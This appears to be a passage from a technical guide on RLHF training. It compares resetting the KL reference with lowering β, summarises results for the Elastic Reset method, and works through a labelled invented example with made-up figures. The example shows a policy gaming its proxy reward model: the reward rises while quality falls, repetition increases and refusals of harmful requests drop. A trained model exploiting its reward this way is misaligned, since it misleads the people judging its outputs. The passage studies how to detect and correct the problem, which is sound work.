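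The best way to choose between lowering β and resetting the reference is to try both. Results from other projects are a poor guide, since resets clearly did better on Ackermann's summarisation task but not on general instructions. Developers can run two short branches from the same checkpoint, one with the SFT model as the reference and β halved, and the other with the reference reset and β unchanged. In the idealised algebra, both branches have the same best policy if the first round has nearly converged. Both should keep the optimiser state, unlike NVIDIA's resets, so that any difference comes from the reference. If the branches do equally well, lowering β is the better choice because it keeps the SFT model as the anchor.

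If Ackermann's account of flat peaks is right, it also pays to keep training for a while after the reward levels off before resetting.

When the two judges disagree, developers should retrain the reward model before resetting the reference, because a reset would let the policy move further in a direction that the reward model already overrates. The best reason to pay for new labels is that continued data collection improved Ziegler's summarisation policies. No experiment has established how far agreement should fall before retraining, so developers have to set that threshold themselves.

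Restoring a checkpoint undoes damage but doesn't remove its cause. In Huang's runs, resuming from the best checkpoint with a modest KL penalty only delayed the next decline. Something else, such as the reward, the data or the algorithm, has to change before training continues. The restored checkpoint should normally keep the reference that was in use when it was saved.

### Elastic Reset

Noukhovitch and colleagues' method resets the policy and leaves the reference unchanged. It keeps a moving average of the policy's weights. Every n steps, it replaces the policy with this average and restarts the average from the initial model. It does not reset PPO's value model.

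| | Reference reset | Elastic Reset |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Unchanged | Replaced with its moving average |
| Reference | Replaced with the policy | Unchanged |
| KL to the reference | Drops to zero | Usually falls part of the way |
| KL to the SFT model | Unchanged, with more room to grow | Usually falls, then grows again |
| Proxy reward | Unchanged | Often dips, then recovers |

A reference reset is suitable when the policy is good but the KL penalty is limiting its improvement. If the policy has instead drifted too far for the reward it has gained, Elastic Reset is more suitable.

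The team's clearest test used a chain of two translation models, from French to English and from English to German. They trained the chain on paired French and German text, so the reward didn't directly depend on the quality of the intermediate English. With no restraint, the German BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, rose to 33.2, but the English BLEU score fell from 36.3 to 29.6. With a KL penalty towards a separate English language model, the scores were 33.2 for German and 30.8 for English. With Elastic Reset, they were 32.9 and 36.3, so the English score didn't fall and the German score was only 0.3 lower than with no restraint.

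On LLaMA-7B, with the same KL coefficient as PPO, Elastic Reset raised the average reward by 0.96, compared with 0.81 for PPO, and left the HumanEval score at 11.0%. In a smaller experiment on writing positive film reviews, Elastic Reset without a KL penalty worked about as well as PPO with its best penalty. Adding a small penalty to Elastic Reset worked better still. None of the three tasks had an independent gold reward, a limitation noted in the paper, and the extra reward models on LLaMA used the same kind of data.

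The interval between resets is hard to choose. The team picked it by watching for signs of overfitting, although changing it made little difference on the film reviews. How far a reset moves the policy back also depends on the decay rate. At 0.995, 27% of the initial model remains in the average after 260 updates, and almost none remains after 2,000. It is therefore worth checking whether the code updates the average at every gradient step or less often.

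### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. A team trains a general assistant against a learned reward model, with β at 0.1 and the SFT model as the first reference. A second judge compares the policy's responses with the SFT model's on 2,000 held-out prompts, and people label 300 new pairs at each checkpoint. The team resets the reference just after taking the step 800 readings.

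| | Step 400 | Step 800 | Step 1,200 | Step 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | 1.86 | 1.92 | 2.63 | 3.29 |
| KL to current reference (nats) | 9.0 | 9.6 | 1.3 | 4.9 |
| KL to SFT model (nats) | 9.0 | 9.6 | 18.0 | 28.2 |
| Win rate, second judge | 61% | 62% | 67% | 58% |
| Proxy agrees with people | 71% | 70% | 68% | 55% |
| Response length (tokens) | 180 | 184 | 196 | 290 |
| Repeated four-token sequences | 2% | 2% | 3% | 11% |
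| Harmful requests refused | 98% | 98% | 97% | 91% |
| Gradient norm | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.3 |

By step 800, the proxy reward, the win rate and the KL have all nearly stopped moving. The reward model is as accurate as it was at step 400, nothing else has got worse, and the gradient norm has fallen by more than half. Generating with λ at 2 raises the win rate to 65%, which suggests the penalty is limiting the policy. The team runs two branches for 200 steps. Halving β gives a win rate of 63%, and resetting the reference gives 66%. That gap is only about twice its standard error, but the other checks are no worse with the reset, so the team keeps the reset.

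Between steps 1,200 and 1,600, the proxy reward rises by another 0.66, but the policy gets worse. The second judge's win rate drops by nine points, the proxy now matches human preferences little more often than chance, and the policy repeats itself and refuses fewer harmful requests. The KL to the current reference is only 4.9 nats, about half its value before the reset, and the per-token KL to the SFT model has barely changed, from 0.092 to 0.097 nats. A team that logged only the reward and KL might therefore let the run continue, or even reset the reference again. A reset at this point would make the policy's faults part of the new reference.

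The team goes back to the step 1,200 checkpoint and keeps the step 800 model as the reference. They collect comparisons that include the repetitive responses from step 1,600 and both refusals and compliant answers to harmful requests, then retrain the reward model. Before resuming, they check that it scores the step 1,600 responses below those from step 1,200. If the new run later reaches 28 nats from the SFT model with a higher win rate and the old refusal rate, the team can conclude that the reward model caused the earlier problems, not the distance from the SFT model.
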